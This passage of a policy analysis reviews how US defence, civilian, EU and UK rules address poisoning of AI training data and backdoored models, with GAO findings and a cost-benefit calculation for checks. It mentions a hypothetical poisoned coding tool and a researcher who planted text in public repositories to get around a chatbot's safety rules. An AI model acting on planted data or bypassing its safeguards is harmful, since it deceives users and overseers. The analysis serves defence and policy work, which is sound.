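Some other sections have a narrower effect. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including DeepSeek's models, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver. The ban is binding, but it covers who made a model and not the data used to train it. An American model trained on the open web may have learned from pages written by people in those countries. Section 1507 stops the defence secretary from abolishing certain cyber red teams without first certifying the decision to Congress. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting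 AI from theft and sabotage, which would be more advice rather than a binding rule.

### Have the policy and the report appeared?

Neither the policy due in June 2026 nor the report due on 31 August appears to be public. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published about three weeks before the August deadline, described the report as still due.

The Pentagon may still have met both dates. The act tells it to send the report to the armed services committees, not to publish it, and the progress update under section 1513 also goes to Congress. However, contractors can't follow a policy they haven't seen, and outside researchers can't check whether it covers training data.

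### From the framework to a contract

Before Section 1513 can affect companies, the Pentagon must finish the framework and then either amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for its contracts, or take "other similar action". Contracting officers would then put the resulting clause into new contracts. A labelling company that signed one might have to record who labelled each image or be in breach of contract.

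The act also requires the Pentagon to build the framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, contractors that handle certain sensitive information must show that they protect it. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would first be subject to it around the end of 2031.

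CMMC is also an imperfect base for rules on poisoning because its main requirements come from a NIST standard for keeping sensitive government information confidential. A contractor could meet all of them and still deliver images with false labels. To address poisoning, the Pentagon would have to add requirements for data integrity, such as source records or a second labeller.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review meant to reduce paperwork while keeping the security, according to Washington Examiner. That phase would have required many more contractors to pass an outside assessment instead of assessing themselves. Section 866 of the 2026 act similarly gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to standardise its cyber rules for contractors and reduce the number that apply only to particular contracts, according to Mondaq's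 *Cyber Protections Set To Advance In Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). A single AI rule for all contractors would fit that aim, unlike a different data clause in each contract.

Even a finished rule would not cover everyone who could poison data. It would apply to companies that contract with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. It could cover Enabled Intelligence, which has its labelling contract directly with the NGA, because labelling is arguably part of development. Subcontractors have no contract with the government, so the main contractor would have to pass the duty on to them. A procurement rule cannot bind a stranger who posts false web pages, but it could require the contractor to check what it collects.

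Suppliers of ready-made commercial products may be even harder to bind. The House version of the 2027 defence act would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Depending on its final wording, this limit could make it harder to demand data records from the makers of commercial language models.

### The Pentagon's software instruction

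The Pentagon has moved faster with its own software teams. Its instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction treats code from an AI tool as "unverified input". Developers remain responsible for the code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security.

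The instruction also directs software teams to keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". This record, much like the list of components that developers already keep for ordinary software, goes into a package of evidence. It is perhaps the closest thing to a provenance requirement in the Pentagon's current rules.

Such a record would be useful after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that Chinese intelligence has poisoned a popular AI coding tool, and that its makers find out nine months later. Nobody can tell which programs are safe, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years of software. An agency with good records could at least list the programs written with the poisoned version and examine those first.

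However, the record covers data used to generate or test software, which may not include the data the supplier used to train the AI tool. A team using a commercial model could probably comply by recording the model's name and version. The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement, and 250 documents are unlikely to seem significant to someone who doesn't know they are poisoned.

The same instruction gives more force to the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which adapts the department's usual process for managing computer security risks so that it covers AI. Guides are normally advisory, but MeriTalk reports that teams writing proprietary software may now use only AI services developed using the guide's requirements and formally approved by the department. The supplier must also promise not to train public models on government data, and must let the department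 audit how its service is used. These terms are binding for coding tools but don't automatically apply to a model that classifies vehicles or summarises intelligence.

### The White House orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner, the order is meant to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and explicitly rejects the idea that security needs a new licensing system for AI developers. It is therefore only indirectly relevant to training data, because it rules out one way the government could have required checks before a company released a model.

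A national security memorandum followed three days later. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but one of its four pillars, "assurance", includes protecting AI systems from unauthorised interference, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Poisoning is unauthorised interference, but a programme manager can't tell from such a general aim what to check.

The memorandum also gave the defence secretary and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so they could adopt new models quickly. The Pentagon's standard framework for assessing models isn't due until June 2027. Officials may therefore buy models under the faster procedures for eight months before they have a common way to assess them. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, anyone would coordinate the two efforts.

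### Bills that would add reporting duties

In October 2026, senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that deals with data more directly. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any sabotage of the data or models. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still correct.

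The 72 hours would start only when the company discovered the incident, and poisoning is hard to discover. The bill would be more useful for spreading news of attacks already found. If one company traced a backdoor to a data supplier, the Pentagon could warn the supplier's other customers. The $100 million threshold would leave out many of the small firms that label or sell data, unless a larger company reported on them.

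The defence act for 2027 may contain something similar. A subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those from development and procurement. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's note, says the proposal includes protected disclosures but that other details are vague. If the protection covers people who report their own employer, a labeller who noticed false labels could report them more safely.

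The same draft reuses two section numbers for other subjects. Its section 1512 is a plan for deploying AI models rapidly, and its section 1513 would update the rules on autonomous weapons. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate's bill would have the Pentagon name a senior official for "adversarial AI" by 1 March 2027 and build a governance structure by January 2028. "Adversarial AI" could mean attacks on American AI, attacks that use AI, or both.

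None of this is law yet. The House committee approved its bill, including the incident programme, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*), and the full House passed a version in July. The Senate's bill stalled over spending and the conflict with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff began merging the two bills in September but that a vote is unlikely before December. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and defence funding at the same time (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), so a budget dispute could delay the AI provisions too.

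### Civilian agencies

The sections of the defence act described above don't apply to the Department of Homeland Security. Its main AI rules come from the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. For "high-impact" uses, agencies have to test the system before using it, assess whether its data is suitable, monitor it and provide human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

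These rules bind the agency, and careful testing and monitoring would catch some crude poisoning. But the rules mainly cover whether a system works properly and respects people's rights, and they don't set out technical checks for tampered data. They also apply only to systems labelled high-impact. When DHS took the Consular Consolidated Database entry off its high-impact list in July 2026, these extra requirements stopped applying to that entry.

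Civilian agencies must also protect their computer systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, such as access limits and integrity checks. These controls were written for ordinary computers, so in August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would select and adapt them for AI. The planned overlays include one for developers and one for agencies that fine-tune predictive models. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI systems.

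At the start of 2026, both projects were still in draft. A final overlay would bind an agency only if its leaders or the budget office told staff to use it. The drafts could nevertheless affect defence contractors, because section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's cybersecurity publications when it writes its framework.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) explicitly names data poisoning and binds private companies directly. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. A maker that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The act doesn't specify which filters or records are enough, so much will depend on technical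 standards.

The act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same vision software to an army and a police force, the act would cover only the police version.

The list of high-risk uses covers some border systems, including software that assesses the risk posed by a traveller, helps to examine visa or asylum applications, or identifies people at the border. Checking travel documents is an exception. Because the list is about decisions on people, it probably excludes an algorithm that looks for odd shapes in a truck's cargo, even though such an algorithm is as open to poisoning as a face recognition system.

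None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An EU amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original act gave some large EU databases for borders and migration until the end of 2030 to comply.

The United Kingdom relies mostly on advice. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but more specific about data than the EU's article. Under it, developers who train on public data should record each item's source and collection date, so that they can check later whether a reported attack is in their data. These records would help against attacks that use expired domains or timed Wikipedia edits, where both the address and the date matter. The Ministry of Defence has separate rules for its own AI projects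 in a 2024 directive, JSP 936. They bind the ministry's staff, and apply to suppliers through contracts.

### What GAO found

Two recent GAO reports show how much progress American agencies have made. For the first, published on 14 October 2026, GAO examined the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme and surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) give the main figures.

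| GAO's finding | Number | Bearing on data security |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | Unclear, as the risks aren't broken down |
| Projects with requirements that didn't match the department's AI tenets | 4 of 10 | General oversight |
| Projects whose officials didn't know if monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 | Indirect, as monitoring can reveal crude poisoning |
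| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 | General oversight |
| Planned responsible AI efforts still incomplete, April 2026 | 29 of 64 | General oversight |

None of these figures measures how well the Pentagon protects its training data. The monitoring figure comes closest, because an agency that stops watching a model won't notice when it gets worse. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample included only ten of several hundred. Even if GAO had picked them at random, 3 in 10 would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent.

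The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told the reporters that it was "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that staff should follow it. The council where officials discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and address the staff shortage. Officials had said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

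Staffing could later affect the Pentagon's defence against data poisoning, because somebody has to read the test results and question suppliers. The report is good evidence that the Pentagon struggles to carry out its own voluntary commitments, but weak evidence about the condition of its data.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, covers a different subject, the use of AI to attack and defend computer networks. Experts told GAO that data quality and privacy were among the difficulties with AI security tools, and that the field had no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI. Data quality is partly a security matter here, because a program trained on network traffic to recognise intrusions may be learning from traffic that attackers produced.

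GAO offers 16 policy options, which it calls a menu rather than recommendations. Several would limit the damage from a poisoned tool. Agencies could check a tool's output before and during use, require a person to authorise important actions, and keep rule-based or manual procedures ready in case the AI fails. None of the 16 headings mentions training data or poisoning.

### Speed or mandatory checks

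The defence secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. There is a reasonable case for this view, since a model stuck in testing helps no one and rivals are developing their own. Detailed rules can also make bad advice compulsory. If the Pentagon had turned the May 2025 advice to outnumber poisoned records into a contract clause, suppliers would have had to pay for extra clean data that gives little protection against backdoors.

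The best argument for mandatory checks is that suppliers have little commercial reason to look for poison. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a company loses money at once when its service goes down, so it invests in keeping the service running. A backdoored model works normally and keeps earning money until someone finds the backdoor. They also mention a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 put text in public code repositories that later let users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1. One person did this alone, although the target was a commercial chatbot.

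Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to produce voluntary security frameworks. They also propose government-led red teams, research programmes and a centre, run through DHS, where AI developers and security agencies could share warnings. The GAO figures give reason to doubt that voluntary measures are enough, since many Pentagon projects only partly followed the department's own tenets.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of delay against the benefit of security. The imaginary border agency can show what that involves. Suppose each new model would find 20 more loads of contraband in 90 days than the old one, and that quarantine and testing delay it by 15 days. The delay then costs about 3.3 missed loads. Suppose also that a backdoor would let 200 loads through in a year and that the checks stop half of all backdoors. If $p$ is the chance that a new model has a backdoor, the checks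 are worth the delay when

$$p\times 0.5\times 200>20\times\frac{15}{90},\quad\text{or}\quad p>3.3\%$$

A quick check of source records that takes one day and stops one backdoor in five would be worthwhile if the chance of a backdoor were at least about 0.6 per cent. At 1 per cent, the agency should do the quick check and skip the slow one. Nobody knows the true chance, and the calculation treats every missed load as equally harmful. A missed missile launcher or a strike on a civilian car would be much worse, and would justify slower checks even if attacks were very rare.

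This favours requiring source records, hashes and incident reports from every supplier. They take little time to produce, and an agency needs them to trace an attack. A general duty to scan models for backdoors is harder to justify, because present scanners miss some backdoors and can't examine models whose weights the supplier keeps secret. Quarantine, second labellers and independent test sets cost more, so the Pentagon would do better to base those requirements on the harm an error could cause. The 500-user threshold in section 1533 is a poor measure of that harm, since a targeting model with few users can do more damage than a drafting tool with thousands.
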